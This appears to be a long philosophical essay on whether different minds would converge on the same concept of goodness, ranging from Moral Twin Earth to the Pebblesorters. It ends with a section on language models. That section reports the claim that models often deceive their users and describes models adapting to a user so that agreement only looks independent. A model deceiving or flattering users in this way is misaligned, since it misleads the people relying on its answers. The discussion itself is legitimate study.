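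Street asked realists how these evolved attitudes are related to the independent truths about value. If they are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have led us anywhere near the truth. A realist may answer that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise such truths, but a simpler explanation is that parents who cared for their children had more surviving descendants, whether or not it was true that they should care. Street concluded that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. On this view, a reflective bee and a reflective human could reach opposite conclusions about killing brothers without either being mistaken.

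David Enoch replied in 2010 that selection could have led us towards the truth about what is good, even if that truth played no part in selection. If survival is at least somewhat good, creatures shaped by selection will tend to value something good, because selection favours attitudes that promote survival. Street answers that replies of this kind rely on a value judgement that selection itself gave us. Even if Enoch is right, his reply gives little support to convergence. A philosophical bee could make the same argument from the premise that the hive's survival is good, and still approve of killing drones.

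Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) defended a form of realism that does predict some convergence. Humans evolved the ability to reason because it was useful, but they can also use it for advanced mathematics, which was of no use to their ancestors. They argue that we can also use reason to see that one person's good matters no more than another's, a belief that natural selection was unlikely to favour. Another species that could reason well might see this too. The principle comes from Sidgwick, who had expected a superior bee to find a milder solution.

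Guy Kahane objected that concern for everyone may be our evolved concern for family and friends with the limits removed, in which case Street's argument applies to it too. Accepting the principle also wouldn't settle what it requires, because a bee that gave equal weight to every creature's good would still need a view of what is good for a bee. If bees cared little about their own survival and a great deal about the hive's, an impartial bee might still approve of killing drones in autumn when food is scarce.

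Perhaps all living things share something more basic, a distinction between good and bad. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces this distinction to an organism's need to maintain itself, which some things help and others threaten. This would explain why a bee, a lion and a human all approach some things and avoid others, but it doesn't give them a shared view about how to treat each other.

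### Convergence after reflection

Species that start with different values might still agree if they thought about those values for long enough. One online essay calls this the convergent morality thesis. The thesis is that a non-tiny fraction of possible minds would want approximately the same things after extensive reflection, and that we would end up thinking those things good. The essay gives this a probability of about 75% but warns that the figure is not robust.

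The main evidence comes from human reflection. People can often make moral progress by thinking, in the sense of reaching conclusions their former selves would have found persuasive. The writer also expects to move further towards the views of intelligent people who have thought longer about a question than they would move towards his. Both tendencies seem stronger in ethics than in matters of taste, which there would be less reason to expect if human values were arbitrary.

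The essay also gives an example of how convergence could fail. A society that valued only paperclips and another that valued only staples would probably both prohibit theft, because theft would reduce production of either. They would agree on many rules but disagree completely about the rules' purpose. Human morality could similarly combine parts that any society would work out with parts specific to humans. The writer gave a 45% chance that human values would converge on something more universal, 15% that they would converge only among humans, and 40% that even individual humans would end up with significantly different values. The higher figure of 75% presumably also includes cases where minds reach a common goal through some kind of bargain.

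A commenter accepted that humans share some moral assumptions and ways of making progress, but doubted that they share enough to produce convergence. Some of the overlap may be mere conformity, which would not extend to societies that had never been in contact. This objection seems worth pressing, because humans who reflect together read the same books, persuade each other, and start with similar emotions. The writer is also less certain of convergence for distant cultures, and his evidence about them comes mostly from past philosophers whose societies had much in common with his own.

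Others have suggested that civilisations too far apart to communicate could share norms by working out what the others would agree to. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers whether the most powerful civilisations in the universe might have such norms and whether humans should respect them. Sharing norms this way requires that such civilisations exist, reason similarly and can predict each other's choices. There is no evidence yet for any of these conditions.

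Other social species might also arrive at a norm of respecting boundaries, which means not entering another's body, home or territory without consent. The norm is simple to state, and nearly any creature would want others to follow it. But to apply it, a species has to decide who has a boundary. Humans would give one to each person, while thinking bees might give one only to the hive, which would allow workers to kill their brothers without violating the norm.

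## Goodness: whether another society could mean something else by it

A reflective bee who believes that sisters ought to kill their brothers may be mistaken about what she ought to do. Or she may mean something different by "ought" than we do, in which case she and a human who says the opposite could both be right. To decide which, an interpreter needs to know what gives such words their meaning. Thin words like "good", "right" and "ought" describe almost nothing, unlike "cruel" and "happy", so the interpreter has to rely mainly on how speakers use them to make decisions.

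### From Twin Earth to Moral Twin Earth

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is another chemical, XYZ, which looks and behaves much like H₂O. The inhabitants of this Twin Earth call it "water". According to Putnam, their word refers to XYZ and ours refers to H₂O, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. If an Earthling says a glass of XYZ is not water and a local says it is, both are right and they are not disagreeing. Putnam argued that such a word refers to the substance speakers have been in contact with when they use it, whatever they believe about that substance.

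Richard Boyd proposed a similar account of "good" in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). He was a naturalist realist, a realist who takes moral facts to be natural facts, like facts about health. On his theory, "good" refers to the property that causally regulates people's use of the word. Roughly, this is the property that their beliefs about "good" things tend to describe more accurately over time. Boyd thought that for moral words this property had to do with human well-being.

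People can therefore be badly wrong about what is good and still be talking about goodness. Eklund (2012), in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, recounts a difficulty Boyd considered. Many people in the sixteenth century believed in the divine right of kings, which suggests that the well-being of kings and nobles regulated their talk of rights. Boyd replied that human well-being in general had regulated it all along.

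Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued from 1991 onwards that "good" does not work like "water". Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes their thought experiment. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth use the words "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" to reason about well-being. They are normally disposed to do what they judge "right", and they treat these judgements as especially important in deciding what to do. A visitor from Earth would not hesitate to call these words moral.

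Now suppose that Earthlings call an action "good" if it produces the most happiness overall, and that this property regulates their use of the word. The twins call an action "good" if they could will that everyone act on the same principle, which was Immanuel Kant's test, and this property regulates their use. Boyd's theory implies that the two words refer to different properties. If an Earthling says that it is good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a twin denies it, they could both be right, like the two people with the glass of XYZ. But Horgan and Timmons think it is clear that the Earthling and the twin disagree. They conclude that Boyd's theory is wrong about "good", even if Putnam's works for "water".

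R. M. Hare earlier made a similar argument about cultures on Earth. One culture may think it wrong not to fight for one's country, while another thinks it wrong to fight. Hare took it as obvious that they contradict each other, so "wrong" must have the same evaluative meaning for both. Eklund points out that a naturalist can accept this, because people who mean the same thing by a word can have different beliefs about what it applies to. Horgan and Timmons ruled out this reply by stipulating that different properties regulate the two words.

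The thought experiment shows that two words can at least appear to share the normative role of "good" while applying to different things. Almost any social creature that deliberates would need a word for settling what to do and for criticising those who do otherwise, so different species could plausibly develop a word with this role independently. But this gives no reason to expect them to call the same things "good". A visitor who had learned only the role could follow the structure of a human moral argument but could not guess which side anyone would take.

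### Whether the two societies would keep disagreeing

Väyrynen argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to this objection, because it required more than a causal link. For "good" to refer to goodness, at least some speakers must be fairly skilled at finding out what is good, so that their beliefs can improve. Väyrynen therefore asks what would happen if both societies kept reasoning about morality without bias or bad luck.

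The two societies might converge, either on the view that one of them already holds or on a third. If they do, the same property very probably regulated both societies' use of "good" from the start. Boyd can then agree with Horgan and Timmons that the societies were disagreeing about the same thing.

If the two societies never converge, a realist has to say that at most one of them is approaching the truth about goodness. The societies must then differ in some other way. Perhaps "good" plays a different role in one of them, but that would remove the main reason to think the words share a meaning. Or one society may have started with beliefs too inaccurate to build on, or used methods unsuited to finding out what is good. Väyrynen thinks it is then no longer clear that both are talking about goodness. A society whose careful reasoning never brings it closer to the truth about goodness may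 be reasoning well about something else, which he calls "quoodness".

He also considers societies that come to agree that every act that both maximises happiness and passes Kant's test is good, but still disagree about what makes these acts good. Earthlings would say that such an act would stop being good if it no longer produced the most happiness, and the twins would deny it. So two minds could agree on every case they had met and still have different views of goodness, and they would discover this only when they met a new kind of case.

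This is a good defence of Boyd, but it gives little support to convergence. On Väyrynen's reading, whether we and the twins mean the same thing depends largely on whether careful reasoners on both planets would end up agreeing, and nobody knows whether they would. The impression of disagreement also seems more robust than he allows. Suppose both societies had reasoned as well as they could for a thousand years, and the Earthlings were about to kill an innocent man to save others. Most people would still say that twins who tried to stop the Earthlings disagreed with them about something.

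### What the impression of disagreement proves

Disagreement may not require that two people refer to the same property. David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell argued in 2013 that people can disagree by using the same word in different ways. Suppose two doctors agree on every fact about a condition, but only one calls it a disease, because they define "disease" differently. Each may be right by her own definition, but they still have something to argue about if insurers pay only for diseases. Similarly, an Earthling and a twin could disagree about what to do even if each said something true in her own language.

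This reply seems important to me because it explains the impression of conflict without requiring the conclusion that Horgan and Timmons draw from it. It also makes the thought experiment poor evidence that other minds share our concept of goodness, because the conflict over the innocent man would be just as real if the two words had only their role in common.

David Merli (2002) objected that the Moral Twin Earth story is too sketchy for anyone to have reliable intuitions about it, because it does not explain how the twins' words came to refer to a different property. Jorn Sonderholm (2013) tried to show that people have no good reason to trust these intuitions, but Horgan and Timmons rejected his argument in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Both objections leave open what people should conclude once someone has filled in the story.

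Janice Dowell argued in 2016 that the intuitions are not evidence, even if everyone shares them. In Putnam's case, English speakers' judgments about whether to call XYZ "water" are evidence because those speakers are competent in English, but nobody on Earth is competent in the twins' language. If she is right, even experiments on ordinary speakers' intuitions, such as Jeffrey Wisdom's in 2021, cannot settle what the twins' word refers to. However, translators do work out what foreign words mean, and they rely heavily on what speakers use a word to do. A translator who found a word that people used to condemn theft, settle disputes and teach children would translate it as "wrong" even if they also condemned eating beans. But a good translation only needs to be close enough for practical purposes, so hers wouldn't prove that the two words apply to exactly the same things.

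### Other accounts of what "good" refers to

Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, defended realism with an idea from David Lewis. How people use a word rarely determines exactly what it refers to. Lewis suggested that, of the properties that fit that use reasonably well, the word refers to one that is especially natural, meaning it marks a real division in the world. If some moral property is natural enough, "good" could refer to it on both planets.

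Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Earthlings' use of "good" fits the happiness property in 95 cases out of 100 and Kant's property in 80, while the twins' use fits Kant's property in 95 and the happiness property in 80. If Kant's property is more natural, and this counts for 20 extra cases, Kant's property scores 100 against 95 on Earth and 115 against 80 on Moral Twin Earth. Both words then refer to Kant's property, and Earthlings are wrong in 20 cases out of 100. If its naturalness counts for only 10 cases, Kant's property scores 90 against 95 on Earth, so the Earthlings' word refers to the happiness property while the twins' word still refers to Kant's.

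This reply resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, since both rely on the world having a small number of distinguished categories. But the reply is only about what words refer to, not whether anyone will discover what that is. A whole species could refer to the most natural moral property while misapplying its word for it every day. The reply also becomes harder to defend as the minds become more different. If thinking bees' use of "good" fitted Kant's property in 30 cases and the survival of the hive in 95, naturalness would have to outweigh a difference of 65 cases for the word to refer to Kant's property. Nobody has yet shown that any moral property is especially natural, whereas chemists can point to the structure of H₂O.

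In *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, Freiman (2014) argues that the thought experiment threatens any naturalist realism that gives moral words definite referents, because such a theory would make moral facts differ between worlds whose relevant natural facts are the same. He replies with the usual Aristotelian view that what makes something good depends on its kind. A good knife cuts well, and a good oak has roots that hold it up. On this view, if the people of both planets have the same nature, the same standard applies to both, so if the two societies disagree about it, at least one is wrong.

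If goodness means being good as a member of one's kind, bees and humans could share the concept even though killing brothers might be good in a bee and terrible in a human. But it is hard to derive the standard from facts about a species. A man who cheats his neighbours and raises twelve healthy children is not obviously defective as a human organism, so an outsider who had studied only human biology might not see what was wrong with him.

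Sean Holland extended Moral Twin Earth to response-dependent theories of value, which face the same objection if the twins approve of different acts. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* objects that Holland's argument works only against direct accounts, which define moral value itself by people's responses. An indirect account might, for instance, define harm by people's responses and then explain wrongness in terms of harm. The twins might then respond to injury and pain much as we do but have different views about when it is permissible to cause them.

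### Eklund's Alternative

The replies so far try to show that the twins' "good" means the same as ours, or that it doesn't matter for Boyd's theory if it seems to. Eklund asks what would follow if it really meant something else. In a scenario he calls Alternative, a community speaks a language much like English, but its words "good", "right" and "ought" apply to different things than ours do, even though they have the same normative roles. Its members may be entirely correct about what they "ought" to do in their sense, and always do it, without doing what they ought to do in ours. Eklund means these words in their most general sense, the one people use to settle what to do once they have taken everything into account.

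Boyd's theory allows for such a community, because a word's causal links do not depend only on its role. Frank Jackson's theory does too. It holds that moral words refer to whatever best fits a society's most firmly held moral beliefs, once the society has removed inconsistencies and other flaws from them. Two societies could each have consistent beliefs and still refer to different things. Eklund adds that realists who reject naturalism do not automatically avoid this possibility, since nothing immediately rules out two communities referring to different non-natural properties.

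If Alternative is impossible, these theories are false. To show what follows if it is possible, Eklund imagines a community that is about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. He writes the community's counterpart of "ought" as "ought*", and supposes that people ought* to do whatever has the best consequences but ought not to sacrifice the child. We tell the community that they ought not to do it. They understand our word and agree, but reply that they ought* to do it. We say that what one ought* to do isn't what one really ought to do. They agree again, and add that what one ought to do isn't what one really ought* to do. Everything they say is true, but we may still feel that they have missed something when they go ahead with the sacrifice.

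It is hard to say what the other community has missed. If we ask which of the two words people *ought* to follow, the answer is trivially ours, and if they ask which one people *ought** to follow, it may just as trivially be theirs. A realist could insist that there is a further question that neither language can express, but few people are comfortable with inexpressible questions. If she doesn't insist on this, she has to accept that there is nothing more to know once we know what each word applies to. She could then care about what she ought to do exactly as before, which Eklund calls the complacent attitude. He thinks it more reasonable to conclude that what we ought to do matters less, objectively, than we had supposed, since the other community can defend its own word equally well.

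Eklund considers whether the further question is about which word refers to the more natural property, a proposal he adapts from the philosopher Ted Sider. He rejects it with an example about food. Suppose one community likes food if and only if it contains enough of a certain chemical, while another likes a miscellaneous range of dishes. The word "tasty" then refers to a more natural property in the first community, but nobody would infer that its members have better taste. Similarly, "ought" might refer to a very natural property without that giving anyone a reason to do what they "ought" to do. This is also a problem for van Roojen's reply, which may explain why two societies refer to the same property but not why either should care about it.

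In his later book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Eklund imagines a "Bad Guy" whose concepts conflict with ours in this way. The puzzle arises only because the Bad Guy's concept has the same normative role as the one we would use to criticise him; if he were merely following the rules of a horrible game he enjoyed, we could criticise him for choosing to play it. Eklund suggests that realists who think reality itself favours some ways of acting should therefore hold that normative role determines reference. Any two words with the same role would then refer to the same property, and Alternative would be impossible.

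Ralph Wedgwood had already proposed a theory of this kind. Roughly, someone who judges that she ought to do something is supposed to then intend to do it, and "ought" refers to the property that makes this step correct. But "correct" is a normative word too, and the other community might have its own word "correct*". Eklund raised the same difficulty against David Copp, who explained "wrong" in terms of "justified or authoritative" standards. A defender of Wedgwood can answer that "correct" must also refer to the same thing in both communities, but this assumes what the theory was meant to explain.

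McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that the proposal does nothing to secure the realists' view. This seems right, because a rule about how words get their reference is a fact about language, and realists wanted reality to favour certain actions whatever anyone's words referred to. *Quasi-naturalism and the problem of alternative normative concepts* distinguishes the concept a word expresses from its reference. Words with the same role might express the same concept but differ in reference, in which case ruling out different concepts would not rule out differences in reference.

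If Eklund's proposal is true, the bee who thinks she ought to kill her brothers and the human who disagrees are talking about the same thing, and at least one of them is mistaken. Their words would apply to the same acts, but they might never agree on which acts those are. An outsider therefore could not use the proposal to predict what bees, humans or anyone else would call right.

### The pebble-sorters

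Yudkowsky takes the opposite view, using a stranger society as his example. In his fable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), the Pebblesorters care only about building heaps of the correct size and scattering incorrect ones. They cannot explain what makes a heap correct, but a reader may notice that every correct size is a prime number. A leader called Biko and his followers built heaps of 91 pebbles, which educated Pebblesorters recognized centuries later as incorrect (91 is 7 × 13). Two countries fought a war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 19 pebbles beside a heap of 103, two numbers whose product is 1,957.

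Boyd's theory fits this history well. Biko's followers were wrong about 91, but being prime regulated their use of "correct" throughout, and over the centuries the Pebblesorters' beliefs about which heaps were correct became more accurate. They infer from this progress that any sufficiently intelligent machine would build correct heaps. They find it absurd that such a machine might prefer heaps of 8, so they see no need to take care in designing one.

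As one commenter on the fable noted, a superintelligent machine would easily see that the Pebblesorters were talking about prime numbers. It might still have no wish to build such heaps itself. Prime numbers are about as likely as any concept to be formed independently, since a civilisation with advanced arithmetic would probably discover them. Other minds can therefore easily identify the heaps that the Pebblesorters call "correct", but the concept does not play the same role in their lives. By contrast, many minds may have a concept that plays the role of "good", but few may apply it to the same things.

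Yudkowsky denies that the Pebblesorters' word means "good" or "right". He writes their version as "p-right" and claims that humans and Pebblesorters could agree on all the facts, including that it is p-right to build a heap of 19 and that there is nothing right about it. He still rejects relativism. He holds that humans really are better than Pebblesorters, because humans care about sentient beings, and that Pebblesorters are only p-better. He expects some other evolved species to do some of what is right, since compassion may be a common adaptation, but he suspects that humour is much rarer.

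Horgan and Timmons's argument suggests a different verdict, since "p-right" guides the Pebblesorters' decisions just as "right" guides ours. But people may feel less sure that they disagree with a Pebblesorter than with a Kantian from another planet. Väyrynen makes the related point that the intuition that the twins' word and ours refer to the same thing would weaken if the twins' property were wholly unfamiliar and no serious theory on Earth identified it with goodness. Many people apparently expect a moral word not only to guide decisions but also to have some connection with how creatures treat each other.

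Yudkowsky's position looks like a clear case of what Eklund calls complacency. He chooses the human perspective because it is right, and grants that the Pebblesorters choose theirs because it is p-right. He would say that anyone who asks which perspective we *should* adopt is already using the human word. The symmetry that troubles Eklund gives a human no reason to start sorting pebbles, so Yudkowsky can reasonably go on caring about people. But his view also implies that a mind with different concerns would not be mistaken about goodness, and so would have no such error to correct by becoming more intelligent.

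### Goodness and what people value

Yudkowsky explains "right" in terms of what humans care about on reflection. Wentworth, in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), argues that goodness and values are different concepts even among humans. He uses "values" to mean roughly the things a person yearns for when she imagines them. His own include a great night of dancing, a mathematical theory of how minds work, and sitting on his balcony watching the city. He learned from parents, teachers, religious figures and books, not from such feelings, that it was good to share toys, follow rules and not pick his nose. He concludes that our shared concept of goodness consists of whatever messages people spread about what others should value.

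A person's values and conventional goodness overlap most in love, which most people yearn for and most moral teaching praises. They can also conflict. A gay man who is taught that men shouldn't be attracted to men usually still feels the attraction, and may also become ashamed of it. Wentworth recommends following one's values in the end, but warns against carelessly discarding conventional goodness. Someone who ignores it may lose his friends' trust, his job or his freedom, and with them much of what he values.

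On this account, parts of goodness could develop in other social species that teach their young. A rule against stealing, for example, helps build trust, which makes it easier for everyone to get what they want. Wentworth traces other parts to disgust, politics, and the convenience of parents and teachers, and there is less reason to expect these elsewhere. An outsider could learn what people call good from sermons and children's books, but to learn what they value, she would have to find out what they long for, which they often don't know themselves.

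Commenters questioned the distinction. One described a twelve-year-old girl who loves a style of dress because older girls wear it. Her enthusiasm came from other people's messages, but it is entirely sincere. Wentworth replied that the style is part of her values if she yearns for the style itself, but not if she mainly fears being left out. Another commenter values helping sick friends but finds shopping for them merely annoying, which suggests that "values" ordinarily includes principles as well as longings. A third described a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and has learned that it is wrong. Wentworth accepted that torture could be part of such a person's values, though he might have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends.

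Wentworth describes where people get many of their beliefs about goodness better than he describes what they mean by it. Someone living in a society where everyone else praises slavery can say that slavery is not good without being confused about the word. If "good" referred to whatever the prevailing messages recommend, she would be wrong about what those messages recommend.

### From full convergence to none

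Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, describes six possibilities in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* and considers all of them plausible. They range from nearly universal agreement about what to value to there being no normative facts.

| | What there is to discover | What minds would end up valuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facts about what everyone should value, which advanced civilisations tend to find and follow | Mostly the same things |
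| 2 | The same kind of facts, but they motivate only part of each mind | Shared moral values alongside individual ones |
| 3 | Only facts about how to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into consistent preferences | Different things, depending on where each mind starts |
| 4 | No such facts, but each person's reflection leads to a stable result | Whatever each person settles on |
| 5 | No such facts, and reflection leads to no stable result | Whatever accidents lead them to, such as having drunk a cup of coffee first |
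| 6 | No normative facts of any kind, even about what is rational | Nothing that anyone could call correct |

The list concerns what minds should value, and Wei Dai deliberately leaves out agreements they might reach by bargaining. Yudkowsky talks of moral facts, but Wei Dai places him nearest the third or fourth possibility because Wei Dai reserves that term for facts that most intelligent beings could discover and find at least somewhat motivating. Societies like those of Earth and Moral Twin Earth would tend to resolve their differences as they advanced if the first possibility is true, but if the fifth is true, even two people with the same upbringing might never resolve theirs.

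It would be hard to tell which of these is true by observing other species. A commenter pointed out that evolution could give most intelligent beings similar preferences even if there were no facts about what they should prefer. So finding a hundred civilisations that all praised kindness would not establish the first possibility. Finding that they disagreed would not refute it either, since they might not yet have thought for long enough.

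Another commenter proposed that humans might agree after reflection, although intelligent beings in general would not. Wei Dai regarded this as a variety of the fourth or fifth possibility. Human agreement would still matter a lot to an outsider trying to learn what "good" means, because she could then try to predict a single answer.

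## Goodness in language models: evidence from systems trained on human text

Language models have been trained on more human writing about goodness than any person could read in a lifetime, and anyone can question them about it. This makes them the best available test of how much of the concept a non-human learner can pick up from text. In 2026, two people who work on the risks of AI reached opposite conclusions about what the models had learned.

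*Dialogue* is the unedited text of a live, typed debate between Gabriel Alfour and the researcher who writes as davidad. Davidad directs a programme on safe AI at ARIA, a British government funding agency. Alfour wants humanity to slow down AI development, a goal davidad does not share.

### Two views of what the models have learned

According to davidad, early language models only mirrored human values, and the leading models grasped a natural abstraction of good at some point between GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) and Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, late 2025). Until 2012 he assumed that a mind superhuman at everything else would also be superhuman at morality. AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself, later convinced him that strategic skill can exist without any moral sense. He still thinks it can, but he now argues that in practice the most efficient way for a system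 to become strategically capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and "correct" them, that is, find more coherent explanations for them.

The claim about correction matters most because a model that had removed the mistakes and local prejudices from the human concept of goodness might have arrived at something that other minds would reach independently. If it only reproduced what people say about goodness, it would have learned the concept from observation.

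Alfour thinks that no human or machine has found a natural abstraction of good. People reason tolerably about situations close to their ordinary experience, but their moral intuitions and moral systems fail badly outside it. He argues that if someone had discovered what goodness is, we could now say what makes one constitution strictly better than another, what a being with power over everyone else should do, and how to settle disputes about abortion and embryo selection.

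davidad tried to answer some of these questions on the spot. He said that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks of pregnancy and extremely severe weight once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour replied that many people see real moral weight in the first weeks, and that survival outside the womb is a doubtful dividing line, since most babies would not survive without their parents either. davidad then agreed that early abortion is not morally neutral, and that people may treat it as a very serious matter in their own case.

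This exchange went much as Alfour would have predicted. It doesn't refute davidad, who says that most humans have not grasped the natural abstraction and that he has only some sense of it himself. But if few humans have grasped it, it is unclear who could check whether the models have.

The two men also accept different kinds of evidence. davidad thinks question-and-answer tests do not measure a grasp of goodness at all. He thinks someone with more than 1,000 hours of experience with language models can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. Alfour would give weight to someone who had put models into many real moral situations and recorded whether they acted well, or to agreement among people both men regarded as experts in morality. Alfour also reports that models asked about good policies in a fresh conversation give contradictory answers that depend heavily on the wording.

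Both accept that models often deceive their users. davidad compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. Her mistakes form a different pattern from those of a student who has only memorised rules, and she is more likely to correct them with practice. The comparison is testable, but he offered no measurements of how models' moral mistakes had changed.

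Alfour's summary is that models can understand our understanding of good more easily than good itself. On this view, a model is like an ethnographer who can state a religion's doctrines perfectly but has learned nothing about whether they are true.

### The comparison with integrals

Later in *Dialogue*, davidad compared morality to computing integrals. An integral is roughly the area under a curve, and the idea of cutting that area into thin strips and adding them up is easy to grasp. Calculating an integral can be much harder. The integral of x² is x³/3, but students have to learn many seemingly unrelated tricks for other functions, and for some, such as e^(−x²), no formula built from the ordinary functions exists. davidad expects aliens to have mostly the same tricks. Goodness could similarly be a simple concept that is difficult to apply.

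Alfour said that if the comparison were true, morality would have a standard definition, whole classes of problems with known solutions, and an agreed set of tools for each class. davidad answered that people have already solved some moral problems, and gave as examples the rights to life and property, the rule of law, and better treatment of animals. Mathematicians also knew the area of a circle and the volume of a cone many centuries before anyone defined the integral. Alfour objected that the many exceptions to the rights to life and property show how little we understand them.

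The history of mathematics weakens Alfour's argument, because it shows that the absence of a definition today is poor evidence that none exists. But people could test early results about areas and volumes physically. Anyone who doubted the formula for a cone's volume could pour three conefuls of water into a cylinder of the same height and width and see that they filled it exactly. Someone who doubts that property rights are good has no such test, and can only consult more people's judgements or see whether societies with these rights turn out in ways people judge to be better.

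davidad asked what progress would change Alfour's mind. Alfour's list included reliable solutions to problems of coordination, such as those that democracies face, knowledge of how to bring up children well, and answers to the disputes over abortion, euthanasia and prison that become common knowledge. davidad predicted that much of the confusion about the classic moral dilemmas would have dissolved by 2032. Even if he turns out to be right, humans who came to agree with each other might still disagree with thinking bees.

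### Forming views by talking to models

davidad said that his confidence in a natural abstraction of good had returned over the previous year as a result of talking to language models about it, and admitted that his earlier self would have found this very suspicious. Alfour had expected it. He argued that people adapt to whatever they spend time with, however intelligent they are. Someone who had to inspect thousands of portraits of a politician would end up with a taste in portraits of that politician. The people who keep using models are also those who get answers that make sense to them, because the others give up.

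davidad accepted much of this. He answered that models adapt to a person much faster than the person adapts to them, and that he had deliberately increased his own adaptation to learn more from them. He also said he would have stayed away from language models if he had cared only about the soundness of his own thinking, and hoped that some people would remain uninfluenced by them.

In the comments, one participant recommended insisting that a model be honest and learning to detect its increasingly subtle deceptions. Another replied that if a person stops finding deceptions, they have more likely become too subtle for him to notice than stopped. It would be more reassuring if he objected to a couple of crude lies and no subtler ones followed.

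The worry is especially serious for a claim about convergence. If two people reach the same answer to a moral question, their agreement is some evidence that the answer does not depend on either of them, but only if they thought about it separately and neither adjusted her answer to please the other. A model that adapts to its user within a conversation can produce agreement that looks independent to the user but isn't. davidad's impressions may be correct, but to rely on them, other people would need evidence that did not come from long conversations.

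### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, offers an explanation of why models might agree with humans about goodness without anyone having found a natural abstraction. It draws on convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because all of them had to move fast through water. Squid live in the same water but look nothing like them, because the shark's shape depends on having a backbone, which squid lack.

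Learners should likewise form similar abstractions when they have similar data, pressures and goals, and a limited range of solutions. Some of these pressures are universal, since computation uses resources in every physical system, which makes short descriptions useful. The post therefore predicts that any aliens would have concepts of arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects, and that aliens of roughly human size would have categories like liquids, containers and tools. It predicts that they would have concepts of promises and money like ours only if they studied Earth or trained on human data.

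The convergent version differs from the natural abstraction hypothesis in attributing agreement between minds to pressures that learners share, and not necessarily to the world. The agreement can therefore be real and useful but still fail when those pressures change.

The post's main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A standard classifier correctly labels a picture of an apple. But someone trying to mislead it can find a tiny change to the picture that makes it confidently answer "toaster", while people still see an apple with some faint noise. The classifier's concept of an apple matched the human one on ordinary photographs and differed from it nearly everywhere else.

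The post describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on each image at several resolutions and required the label to stay the same across them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. The classifiers therefore learned a human-like concept of mountains from ordinary photographs, but only because their labels had to stay the same across resolutions.

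The example suggests that a model could agree with people about every moral case anyone had tried and still have a different concept of goodness. Suppose a model and its users rate a million plans. Their ratings differ by less than a point on all but one plan, which the model rates at +100 and people would rate at −50. Someone who checked 1,000 plans at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of finding that plan. A powerful system that carried out whichever plan the model rated highest would choose it every time. For this reason, the post's author worries about what would happen if Claude Opus 3, which some people think has found a natural abstraction of good, had found only a convergent one.

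Several commenters saw no clear difference between the two hypotheses. One wrote that the only pressures that matter are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, and that these are nearly universal. If minds converge under those pressures alone, it makes little difference whether we say the abstraction is in the world or in the learners. Another, in a later copy of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, pointed out that the convergent evolution of wings and the physical laws of flight are parts of one phenomenon, since wings would not have evolved repeatedly without those laws.

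This objection is fair for temperature and probably for wings. The distinction matters more when the shared pressures are narrow. One commenter cited research that traces human moral instincts to our evolution as intelligent primates living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. On this account, human cultures would converge on something like "good", but thinking social insects might not. Someone replied that instincts are not concepts, because humans have concepts of both selfishness and altruism though they are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic. The first commenter doubted that "good" as humans know it is a natural abstraction for all agents, but thought it might well be one for any agent trying to predict humans.

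### Measuring whether models represent the world alike

Researchers have tried to measure convergence between models directly, starting with how models represent things in general, before anyone looked at values. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a 2021 paper described an "Anna Karenina scenario", named after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, in which all successful models are alike and each unsuccessful one fails in its own way. Most of that work compared only vision models. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that models trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, come to share a single statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

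To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers show the first a set of pictures and the second their captions. Each model turns each item into a long list of numbers, and the researchers calculate which items each model places close together. One score, mutual nearest neighbours, is

s = (1/nk) · Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

where n is the number of items, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k items closest to item i in each model. If k is 10, and the two models on average share three of each item's ten neighbours, s is 0.3. This score is local, because it ignores everything except the neighbours. A global score such as centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two models' complete tables of similarities between items.

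Two random models that have never seen data can also score above zero. Maria Brbić's group at EPFL, a Swiss university, found two causes, described in *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026). CKA rises by chance when models use more numbers for each item. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. With 32 layers in one model and 24 in the other, there are 768 pairs, any of which could match well by chance. Larger models tend to have more layers and use more numbers for each item, so their scores rise even if they have nothing more in common.

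Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the captions, so that the pictures no longer matched them, and calculating the score again many times. They set a threshold τ that shuffled scores rarely exceed, and then computed

calibrated score = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.32. The calibrated scores are 0.125 and about 0.118, so the large model no longer scores higher.

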